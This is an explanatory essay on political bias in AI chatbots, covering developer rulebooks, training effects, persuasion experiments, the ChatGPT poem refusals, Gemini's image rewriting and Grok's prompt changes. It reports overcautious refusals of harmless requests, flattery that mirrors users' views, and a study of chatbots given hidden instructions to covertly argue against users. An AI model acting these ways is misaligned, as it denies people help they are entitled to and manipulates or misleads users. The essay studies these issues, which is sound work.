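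A user's question can also contain a false statement. Someone who asks why the government is hiding the real unemployment figures assumes that it is hiding them. Answering without challenging that assumption treats it as true, but challenging it may make the model look partisan. OpenAI revised its rulebook in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

Developers also have to curb flattery, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their ratings can score higher by agreeing. OpenAI warned in 2023 that customisation, taken too far, could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Two years later, an update to its GPT-4o model made the model more flattering. Under the Model Spec, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question, and a model should not change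 its stance just to agree. A model would break this rule if a user asked whether the current or the former president is better and it replied, "I like whichever president you like!"

A flattering model agrees with whoever is typing, so it has no consistent political slant and might appear balanced in a test that averaged over many users. But a supporter and an opponent of rent control would each come away more certain of their view without hearing a good objection.

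OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to respect users' independence, but they disagree about how firmly a model should push back. OpenAI wants its models to act as a "firm sounding board" for people's ideas. Anthropic has taken a gentler approach on some subjects. According to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), one of the character traits on which it trained Claude is the belief that, on topics that might involve biases, it is not Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives, and that Claude should present objective data instead.

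### One-sided answers on contested questions

OpenAI argues that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, so its models must never steer users to advance the models' own agenda. Steering includes leaving out relevant facts and emphasising one side's points. OpenAI thinks refusing to discuss a controversial subject can also be steering, because the refusal implicitly endorses the status quo.

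How the model should respond depends on the question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence. On most moral questions it should set out the main views without taking a side, although it should clearly state that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives the revenue and fairness arguments for it, then the investment and growth arguments against it, and leaves the decision to the user's priorities. On disputed topics in general, a model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. That instruction doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, which matters when a view is popular with voters but has little support among economists.

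Balance is only a default, and the user can ask for one side's case. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can also instruct its app to argue against affirmative action, and the app's users may not know this. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where it says customisation by others must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

Anthropic aims for much the same behaviour in its own apps. It wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to use neutral terms where possible and to represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. A model meets the company's standard, the "Ideological Turing Test", if it can describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

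Anthropic put these rules in Claude's system prompt and says they can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that better match a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions "alongside more progressive viewpoints". Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024 and calls the process experimental. Businesses that build their own products on Claude do not have to follow these standards.

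These instructions can conflict. Under another trait, Claude should not produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. But if Claude writes the best case for a carbon tax, as the system prompt allows, a campaign could print it on a leaflet. The written trait gives little guidance on how much influence is undue, so that has to be determined in training. OpenAI's rule is more permissive and allows its models to write an openly persuasive speech for a candidate.

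### One adviser for a very large public

Few people think newspaper columnists or teachers should be trained out of their political views, but a chatbot is different because so many people consult the same one. Suppose 1,000 columnists each have 100,000 readers and win over 1% of them. If half the columnists lean left and half lean right, their effects roughly cancel out. If a single chatbot serves the same 100 million people and also wins over 1%, it moves a million of them in one direction. Its conversations are also private, so a rival with a better argument has no chance to reply.

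In early 2023, Semafor played down this danger, judging ChatGPT's answers about as politically consequential as a Magic 8 Ball's because the chatbot got so many basic facts wrong. Models have since become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against human persuaders in typed conversations about ten British policy proposals. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something neutral.

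Ordinary members of the public moved participants by 4.7 points. Elite debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters included four world champions and had researched the issues for about eight hours. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. In another test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

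Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The models had instructions to persuade, so these results do not show how far an ordinary answer with a slight lean would move anyone.

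Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fit naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

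The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote, the covert persuasion shifted about 1% of votes, with a margin of error that included zero, and the open conversation shifted 21%.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue for basic income. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a policy that comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money and AI. But after five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, and 40% still never saw a mention. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations for them, less than a sixth of the effect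 of the open conversation.

The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so the gap between the two methods may narrow over time. In their related test about social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations shrank to 0.101 after three weeks. The experiment also covered only one policy over eight weeks, while people may use the same chatbot for years.

These results make secret campaigns in unrelated conversations look less dangerous than many people feared. They also suggest that restraint matters most when a user raises a political subject, because the chatbot then has an opportunity to persuade that the covert version lacked. Chatbots usually answer such users without being instructed to persuade, so the effect of their answers probably lies between the two that Velez and colleagues measured. Even an effect of 1 percentage point among 100 million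 users could decide a close vote.

### Legal and reputational damage

One of the Model Spec's goals is to keep OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. Avoiding legal harm includes obeying local law. If a country's law requires a model to omit something that OpenAI's own rules would allow, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

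Companies have a sound commercial reason to prevent outputs that could damage their reputation. Early in 2023, a Twitter user showed that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden's positive attributes but not one about Donald Trump's. According to Semafor, the post got 29 million views within days, and Elon Musk called the matter "a serious concern". The company could have prevented this episode by having ChatGPT treat the two politicians alike.

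Protecting the company may sometimes conflict with giving a good answer. An accurate paragraph about a powerful politician's record can cause a company more trouble than an evasive one, and the people who complain most effectively may have no better case than those who stay quiet. OpenAI acknowledges that its goals can conflict. It does not want its models to pursue the company's goals as goals of their own, but it does want the statement of goals to help settle doubtful cases in applying the rules. Concern for its reputation could therefore decide a close case about a political answer. Of the reasons OpenAI gives, protecting the company offers the least assurance of balance, because the pressure on a company changes with whoever is in power.

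### How a harm rule can affect political answers

OpenAI may never have decided to treat Trump differently. Semafor's sources said the company had never created a rule or training to avoid him, which fits Semafor's suggestion that ChatGPT had learned to treat his name as a warning sign.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose raters see 100 answers about politician A and 100 about politician B. Because people write more abuse about A online, 70 of the answers about A are inflammatory, compared with 20 of those about B. The raters follow their instructions exactly, marking down the inflammatory answers and approving the rest. A reward model trained on these ratings could be right about A 70% of the time by giving a low score to every answer that names A. If it relies on that shortcut, it also gives a low score to polite poems about A, and further training teaches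 the chatbot to avoid writing them, while it remains free to write polite poems about B.

Developers can fix this by collecting more calm, well-rated answers about A, so that the name no longer predicts the score. But they first have to notice the problem. OpenAI says a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

The same thing can happen on subjects unrelated to party politics. In the Model Spec, OpenAI warns against refusing a question about legal insider trading, such as when company executives buy or sell their own firm's shares within the rules. A model that has learned to avoid the topic of insider trading may refuse because of the phrase alone. OpenAI also wants its models to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who has shown no intention of building one.

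AI raters can also apply a harm rule too literally. *SpecEval* used AI judges to check compliance with OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm, which tells models to give only generic safety advice and a disclaimer. The judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. A model trained on such ratings would learn to withhold emergency help.

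Semafor offered its explanation for the Trump refusal as only one possibility. Someone could have tested it by asking for poems about left-wing politicians who attract as much abuse online. If ChatGPT had refused those too, a learned warning sign would have been a more likely cause than partisanship. The results could still have been politically uneven, because people may write more abuse about one party's politicians than the other's, and raters may be quicker to call an argument inflammatory when they disagree with it.

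### Where to set an output check

An output check also makes mistakes. It typically gives each answer a risk score and blocks those above a threshold that the developer chooses. Suppose 1,000 out of a million answers are harmful, and the check catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block 950 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones. About 91% of the blocked answers would be harmless, because harmless answers are so much more common.

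The developer can move the threshold, but any change has a drawback. The middle row of this table shows the setting just described, and the other rows show invented figures for a looser and a stricter setting.

| Setting | Harmful answers blocked | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
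| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |

Going from the loose setting to the middle one stops another 150 harmful answers but blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 60 for each harmful answer stopped. Going from the middle to the strict setting blocks 999 harmless answers for each additional harmful one stopped. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers are. Even the strict setting may be worthwhile if those answers would help someone make a biological weapon, which is why Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Blocking 60 legitimate answers to stop one crude insult about a politician is hard to justify.

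A better check can improve both figures at once, as Anthropic's retrained biology check did. Developers can also make each mistake less harmful. In September 2025, OpenAI replaced its style of refusal with "safe completion", in which a model explains what it cannot provide and helps with the rest. Neither change removes the trade-off. In 2023, OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused some requests it should have answered and answered some it should have refused. Changing only the threshold would have reduced one of these problems and worsened the other.

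These totals can also hide a political difference. Suppose the harmless answers in the middle row include 10,000 that argue for less immigration and 10,000 that argue for more. The check was trained on threats and slurs, and some of their vocabulary also appears in ordinary arguments for tighter borders. It wrongly flags 6% of the first group and 2% of the second, so it blocks 600 answers on one side and 200 on the other. The overall rate of false alarms could still be 1%. The developer would have had a good reason to install the check and might never have thought about immigration, but it would block three times as many answers arguing for less immigration as for more.

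The engineering reasons justify having checks and adjustments, but they do not show that any particular one is politically neutral. OpenAI describes decisions about what counts as "helpful and safe" as "inherently value-laden", and Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias. A company that calls a slant a bug is saying that it did not intend the slant. Finding out whether the product treats both sides alike requires comparing the answers each side gets, as Anthropic has begun to do with matched requests from opposing sides.

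## The case that the adjustments are ideological programming

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is one of the harshest critics of the adjustments, but he does not ask for chatbots without limits. He notes in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every country bans some content and that nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. He objects to who sets the limits and how far they spread.

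Elon Musk, Alex Epstein and David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI and crypto czar, have made related complaints. Put together, the critics' statements make the following argument:

1. People at the company choose the raters, write their instructions and pick the traits that training rewards. In a December 2024 interview reported by UnHerd (2024), Andreessen said that "large sets of people in these companies" determine the policies, write them down and encode them.
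2. Those choices carry values. Companies talk about aligning AI with human values, and Andreessen's essay asks, "Whose human values?"
3. The people who make the choices are few and politically unrepresentative. The essay places them among the "American coastal elites". In the interview, Andreessen said that AI companies "were born woke", a mostly hostile word for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender, and that most of their employees agree with that side.
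4. Users cannot see most of the choices. When ChatGPT refused to argue for fossil fuels, Epstein had to ask Sam Altman on Twitter what the policy was. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator, told Semafor that some of ChatGPT's disclaimers seemed "hard coded" and that someone appeared to have "their thumb on the scale".
5. A default that very many people use shapes what they believe. Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything", including schools, health care and government.
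6. A small group with unusual politics is therefore moving public opinion in its own direction, through settings that the public did not choose and cannot inspect.

OpenAI has conceded much of this, including that its decisions carry values. In a podcast quoted in Brookings' *The politics of AI*, Altman said that the bias of the human raters worried him most. Asked whether a company's employees could affect the bias of its system, he answered "One hundred percent" and stressed the need to avoid groupthink in San Francisco.

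The claim that these people are unrepresentative is less well supported. Andreessen's essay gives no figures on their politics, and the staff who write the rules are often not the people who rate the answers. AppleInsider reports that one of Apple's subcontractors, based in Barcelona, employs about 200 people to work through prompts and results. If San Francisco's politics influence a model, they may do so mainly through the raters' instructions.

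How far a default shapes opinion probably depends on how often users raise politics themselves, as the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggested.

Andreessen also argued that limits on the worst content will turn into limits on opinion. Once a company has a way to block hate speech, he wrote, government agencies and activists will demand that it block more. He called this slippery slope "an inevitability", based on what he had seen in social media. Chatbots have not followed that course so far. OpenAI told its reviewers that ChatGPT should argue for fossil fuels on request, and Anthropic loosened its biology check within weeks of launching it. But a few years may be too short a time to judge his prediction.

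The critics have political and commercial interests. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reports that Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. His firm also invests in start-ups. Musk was reportedly assembling a team to compete with OpenAI less than three months after he accused it of making its AI "woke". Their argument could still be right, but their confidence isn't evidence for it.

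### Slant and lying

Musk's version of the charge is about truth. Vice reported that in December 2022 a Twitter user asked Altman to "turn off the woke settings for GPT". According to Fortune (2023), Musk replied on December 16 that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. Sacks took up the point in May 2026, warning in Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'* that an AI taught to lie "can lie to us about what it's doing".

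Sacks predicts that a model rewarded for false statements on one subject may learn to make them on others. This is possible, since training teaches models habits that nobody planned. But his examples were some inaccurate pictures and a poem about Trump that a model did not write, and neither involved a model misreporting its own actions.

Musk equates "woke" with lying, but this is true only when the slanted answer is false. A chatbot that says the rich should pay more tax has taken a side without stating a falsehood. Sacks has said that AI should be "politically unbiased and strive for the truth", and those aims can conflict. Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* asks whether Sacks thinks the truth is whatever the average voter believes, and notes that the invasion of Iraq was popular in America in 2003.

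### Intent and effect

In the December 2024 interview, Andreessen called AI censorship "100% intentional". Sacks shared the clip with the comment "Make Orwell Fiction Again", according to MRC Free Speech America (2024), an advocacy site. Their claim that developers mean to promote an ideology is stronger than the claim that developers' choices favour one side, intentionally or not.

Andreessen argued that what users experience is overwhelmingly intentional because people at the companies write the policies down. But people can write a rule on purpose without intending all of its effects. For example, training a chatbot to follow a rule against insults can make it avoid a politician who is often insulted.

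The newsletter Out of Control defines "woke AI" as a system "deliberately manipulated so that, on average, its outputs favor or exclude" a viewpoint. The definition doesn't specify whether the slant must be deliberate or only the adjustment. If only the adjustment must be, almost any adjusted chatbot with a slant would qualify. If the slant must be, a critic has to show what the developers wanted. In a middle case, staff notice a slant they did not seek and release the product anyway.

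Whether the developer intended a slant matters little to a user who gets a one-sided answer, but it matters more for predicting how the company will respond to a complaint. A developer who didn't want the slant has a reason to remove it, while one who did has a reason to make it harder to spot.

Sacks has also complained of "woke AI" in a dispute that had little to do with a chatbot's answers, accusing Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through states such as California. According to 404 Media, he was referring to Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI and its support for a California bill that requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic's position on these laws is not evidence of how Claude answers political questions, and the bill would make some of the companies' hidden choices public.

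### The Trump and Biden poems

In February 2023, a tweet showed ChatGPT refusing to write a poem praising Trump but writing one praising Biden. This improved on Epstein's screenshot in one respect, because the two requests differed only in the name. Any difference in treatment therefore had to come from the name or from chance.

A single screenshot of ChatGPT writing a poem about Biden but refusing one about Trump may well be the result of chance. Suppose ChatGPT refused one in ten political poems at random, and 10,000 people asked for a poem about each man. About 900 of them would get only the Biden poem, and another 900 would get the reverse. Because many people already suspected ChatGPT of leaning left, a screenshot from the first group would spread much further.

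Brookings researchers repeated the test in mid-April, about ten weeks after the tweet, and found the same unequal treatment, which makes a fluke unlikely. When they checked again in early May, ChatGPT was willing to write about Trump. They do not say how many attempts they made each time, which matters because other answers changed from one attempt to the next. For example, the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT sometimes supported prosecuting people for low-level offences such as shoplifting and sometimes did not.

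The Brookings researchers also asked ChatGPT whether Biden was a good president, and whether Trump was. ChatGPT began both answers by saying it was neutral, but it mentioned several "notable accomplishments" only for Biden. The openings suggest that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be balanced, or at least to look balanced, but the difference between the answers shows that OpenAI had not succeeded.

These results are decent evidence that ChatGPT treated the two politicians unequally, but weak evidence that anyone planned it. Semafor's explanation, that ChatGPT had learned to treat Trump's name as a warning sign, does not require a political motive. The slow repair fits this account. OpenAI could have deleted a line from the system prompt the same afternoon, and the widely shared tweet gave it good reason to hurry. But Altman wrote that making the default settings more neutral was "harder than it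 sounds", and ChatGPT was still refusing in April. A habit learned in training would take about that long to correct, although OpenAI would also have been slow if it had wanted to keep a deliberate rule.

Semafor wrote that "all the evidence points to unintentional bias". Its evidence on whether there was a rule about Trump came from people at OpenAI. It also argued that ChatGPT cannot discriminate in any conventional sense because it does not understand politics. That does not defend OpenAI, since the critics are accusing the people who trained ChatGPT, not the software.

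### Gemini's pictures of the past

A year later Google gave the critics a much better case. At the start of February 2024 it let users of its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to show white people. Andreessen and Sacks both cite another result, a Black George Washington. Google switched the feature off about three weeks after launch. The New York Times' *The chat-bot culture wars are here* traces Republican complaints about AI bias back at least to these pictures. In July 2025 Trump issued an order against "woke AI".

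In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive who oversaw Search, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may not want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it wrongly classed as sensitive.

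Gemini did not draw the pictures itself. It added to the user's request and passed the result to a separate image generator called Imagen 2, according to Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*. Google did not confirm the instructions Gemini followed when it did this. Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, gives a fuller account for the news site Pirate Wires, based on people close to the project whom he does not name:

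- Google had a written diversity "preamble" several pages long.
- One language model used the preamble to generate examples, and Google trained a smaller model on them.
- The smaller model rewrote each user's request. "Show me an auto mechanic" could become several requests, including one for an Asian mechanic laughing and one for an African American woman holding a wrench.
- The image generator checked the rewritten requests against ordinary safety rules, drew the pictures and checked those as well.

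If this account is right, it explains the false pictures. The smaller model would handle a request for a German soldier of 1943 just as it handled one for a mechanic, so the image generator would receive a request for a Black or Asian soldier and draw one.

Gemini's pictures are better evidence of a deliberate, political adjustment than a refusal is. A senior executive said that Google had made the adjustment, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the output. It concerned how often different ethnic groups should appear, which is a contested political subject in America, whereas an instruction to mark down insults mentions no group. The errors, such as a picture of a Black Viking, also match the adjustment. An unexplained refusal may come from cautious raters, an unlucky association with a name or chance, but none of these would produce such a picture.

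Gemini's refusals to show white people resemble ChatGPT's refusal to write about Trump. Google's Prabhakar Raghavan blamed Gemini's refusals on excessive caution and said that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. Outsiders cannot check that explanation without seeing what Google trained the model to avoid.

Google made the adjustment deliberately, but it had a purpose besides politics, which was to fix a known fault. Earlier image generators had drawn complaints because they usually showed chief executives as white men. In July 2022 OpenAI began adding words such as "Black" and "female" to users' image requests without showing them the change. Google's pictures of Black Nazis did not help anyone who wanted more diversity. Sacks linked the Washington pictures to President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion.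 Biden signed that order in October 2023, more than a year after OpenAI began making a similar adjustment.

Solana's sources describe worse conduct by Google than Raghavan's post does. They told him that the Gemini team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch and knew that the diversity system spoiled even harmless requests. One of them said the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on it. If they are right, Google released a product with a known fault, which is worse than an honest mistake but doesn't show that Google wanted the fault. Solana's article is openly hostile to Google's management and its diversity policies, and readers cannot check anonymous sources. The sources and Raghavan agree on the main point, that Google added the diversity on purpose.

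Gemini's written answers drew complaints as well. Musk often cited one in which the chatbot seemed unable to say whether he or Adolf Hitler was worse. When Business Insider tried the same prompt, Gemini called the comparison "inaccurate and grossly inappropriate", according to Entrepreneur. Google may have fixed the answer by then, or Gemini may have always given varying answers to the prompt. Musk's example could not show how Gemini usually replied.

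Google's co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that Gemini had a slant but said Google did not intend it. "We haven't fully understood why it leans left in many cases," he told an audience in early March 2024, as quoted in Fox Business' *Google co-founder says company 'definitely messed up' on Gemini's image generation*. He said Gemini should now be "at least 80% better" on the cases the company had tested.

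He also said that any text model, including ChatGPT and Musk's Grok, would produce some answers that "definitely feel far-left" if people pushed it. If he was right about Grok, the politics of Google's staff cannot be the whole explanation. Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described another possible cause to Good Morning America, which is that most training text leans left.

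### What evidence of intent would look like

An instruction to mark down accurate essays that argue for one party would be direct evidence of intent to bias the model. OpenAI instructed reviewers in its published guidelines not to favour any political group, which is evidence against such intent. But a company that wanted a slant would be unlikely to say so publicly, so documents it never meant to publish are more informative.

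In April 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* described a leaked document of about 170 pages that tells raters how to rank AI answers for Apple. The earliest of its several versions dates from September 2024. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Politico later reported that after Trump won the presidency, Apple changed its guidelines on diversity programmes, vaccines, elections and Trump himself. Apple and its subcontractor denied a change of policy. AppleInsider thought Politico had twisted the story, but noted that neither company denied updating the guidelines regularly.

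Unlike screenshots of a chatbot, dated versions of the same document can show what a company changed and when, though the reason is harder to establish. Apple revised its guidelines in March 2025, four months after the election. It may have done so routinely or to avoid trouble with the new government. If Politico's interpretation is right, the case counts against Andreessen's explanation, because Apple would have been adjusting its model to suit a Republican president, out of fear or commercial prudence, even though Andreessen says most people at AI companies are on the other side.

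Internal messages would be the best evidence of motive. Solana obtained screenshots from Google, but the ones he describes are about office language, such as advice to avoid the phrases "build ninja" and "sanity check". They make it more believable that some Google staff held strong progressive views, but do not show what anyone told the Gemini team to do. Neither Solana's article nor Semafor's contains a message in which a manager asks for left-leaning answers, although reporters see only a small part of these companies' internal messages.

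A company could also test its ratings for political bias by giving its raters pairs of equally accurate essays, one for each side of a dispute, and publishing how often they preferred each side. A consistent preference for one side would show that the raters' politics had influenced the training. If managers saw that result and kept using the ratings unchanged, they could no longer call the slant an accident.

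## The case that no setting is politically neutral

A third position in the dispute is that no chatbot is politically neutral, although people who ask a company to remove an adjustment often assume that removing it would leave a neutral one. A base model without any post-training adjustments still has the leanings of its training text, and a model that keeps some of the adjustments follows those. Somebody has chosen the result in either case, so deleting a rule is as much a political choice as writing one.

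*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for this view. The midpoint between left and right is not neutral, because moderate opinions are political positions too. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone holds. And because output is partly random, a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a one-sided answer. If Fisher and colleagues are right, no developer can fully reach the goal set in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction".

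### Hagendorff's defence of a left lean

Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart goes further and defends the lean that most tests find. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues as follows:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion. These rules express concern for harm and fairness, the values that matter most to liberals. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and sanctity, which the training leaves out.
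3. Honesty means following the best evidence. Denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict that side more often.
4. A model that has learned both lessons will therefore score as left-leaning. Researchers who call the score a defect are in effect asking developers to undo the training.

The second step is the weakest, because both sides of most moral disputes claim to be preventing harm. Opponents of abortion think it kills a child, and supporters of long prison sentences want to protect future victims. An instruction to avoid harm favours neither side until somebody decides which harms count, and that decision could go either way. Hagendorff also cites research linking left-leaning governments to lower inequality, less militarisation and longer lives. But he chose those outcomes using ethical theories that already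 prioritise harm reduction and fair distribution, and someone who cared more about growth or public order would have chosen others. He also writes that developers such as Anthropic do not instruct their models to honour tradition, but four months later Anthropic published a list of Claude's traits that included respect for traditional values and institutions.

Some experimental evidence supports the third step. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained 12 small reward models to give true statements higher scores than false ones. The training statements covered everyday facts, science and encyclopedia entries, and the researchers removed the few that touched on politics. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.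 Eleven of the 12 models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

The pattern by topic fits Hagendorff's explanation badly, though. If the lean came from respect for scientific consensus, it should have been largest on subjects such as climate change. In Fulay and colleagues' regression, it was more than three times as large on labour unions, where no comparable consensus exists. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared habits of wording, but this seemed to explain the result for only one of their four training datasets. They could not identify the cause of the rest.

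Hagendorff's conclusion also depends on how the tests define "left". He concedes that many of the tests are poor, especially the multiple-choice ones, but finds the agreement among so many studies convincing. Studies may agree because they share a flaw. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that if a model can only agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more, it cannot answer that there are arguments on both sides. Its measured lean may come from the format. The paper's own measure had a similar problem, because it placed a model's balanced answers slightly on the Republican side of zero.

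Some tests also mix facts with values, as the German survey of environmental attitudes did. Hagendorff's appeal to honesty is a good defence of a model that agrees that humans are warming the planet, but a weak defence of one that supports a carbon tax.

### Accuracy against balance

Other people who doubt that neutrality is possible object to treating the sides equally when one of them has the facts wrong, without claiming that either side deserves to win. Journalists call this false balance, and it often comes from a sincere wish to be fair. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence for one of them.

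One response is to use different standards for different questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a flowchart, based on interviews with senior experts, that separates factual questions from "should" questions, requests to argue one side, and questions with a false premise. Each kind has its own test of balance, and treating a weak claim as equal to a well-supported one counts as a failure. The flowchart's final verdict is "approximate neutrality", because its designers do not think any set of rules can settle the matter completely.

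An accurate answer to a factual question can still be unfair. Stray (2025) notes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a writer can mislead people with only true statements by choosing which to include and how to frame them. A chatbot could pass a fact-check while mentioning only crimes by immigrants, or only the taxes they pay.

An appeal to accuracy also cannot excuse unequal treatment on questions of values. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test from 2026 in which 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70% of those from DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments. Both models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Research can address whether executions deter murder, but it cannot settle whether the state may kill a murderer, and a model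 that gives only one answer to that second question has taken a side. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Only the objection about scientific consensus appeals to accuracy, because human rights are values, however widely people share them.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. It was also the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, namely that this could strengthen the economy. Many people would say conquest does not deserve balanced treatment. A policy of presenting both sides depends on someone first deciding well which questions are open to debate.

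### Where the centre lies

Whether an answer is centrist also depends on the country and the year. Fulay and colleagues warn that a factual matter can become partisan, as climate change did, and that a fierce dispute can die down. A model's answer could move from the middle of public debate to its edge without changing.

Switzerland is an unusually good place to test this because its parties cover a wide political range and its citizens vote on individual policies several times a year. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that 184 members of the Swiss parliament had also answered. All the models scored to the left of the parliament's average. He then gave leading models short official summaries of 48 real referendums and had them vote. On the questionnaire, the eight models he could compare agreed with the Social Democrats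 more than with the Centre party, by 4 percentage points. On the referendums, they agreed with the Centre more, by 22 points. Part of that change comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no vote, but the direction also reversed.

GPT-5.4 sided with the majority of voters in 47 of the 48 referendums, so it was very close to the centre if voters define the centre. It may have learned some of the results in training.

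The language of the question matters too. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral texts on 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where each neutral text fell between the other two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. The effect of language changed with the topic, so a developer could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed lean for each language. These systematic differences were small compared with the effect of rewording the request, which accounted for most of the total variation.

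The choice of yardstick does not fully explain the lean. If models held one fixed set of opinions and only the national centre moved, they should look left-wing in some countries and right-wing in others. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found them on the centre-left in each country it studied. In Spain they were closest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties, and far from the conservatives. The paper's findings are hard to reconcile with Barmettler's because both studies compared models with votes on concrete proposals.

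A developer could avoid party politics by choosing a standard outside it. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, compares models' answers with the values of the German constitution. Those values give clear guidance on equal rights but much less on the top rate of tax.

### Grok's retuning

Grok is the best-known attempt to correct a perceived left slant. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, says it is committed to political neutrality. In June 2025, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

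xAI keeps a public repository of Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could see what the company changed. Over the July 4 weekend it added new instructions. One, as Willison quoted it, told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt. With the version from May, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 version it named the left.

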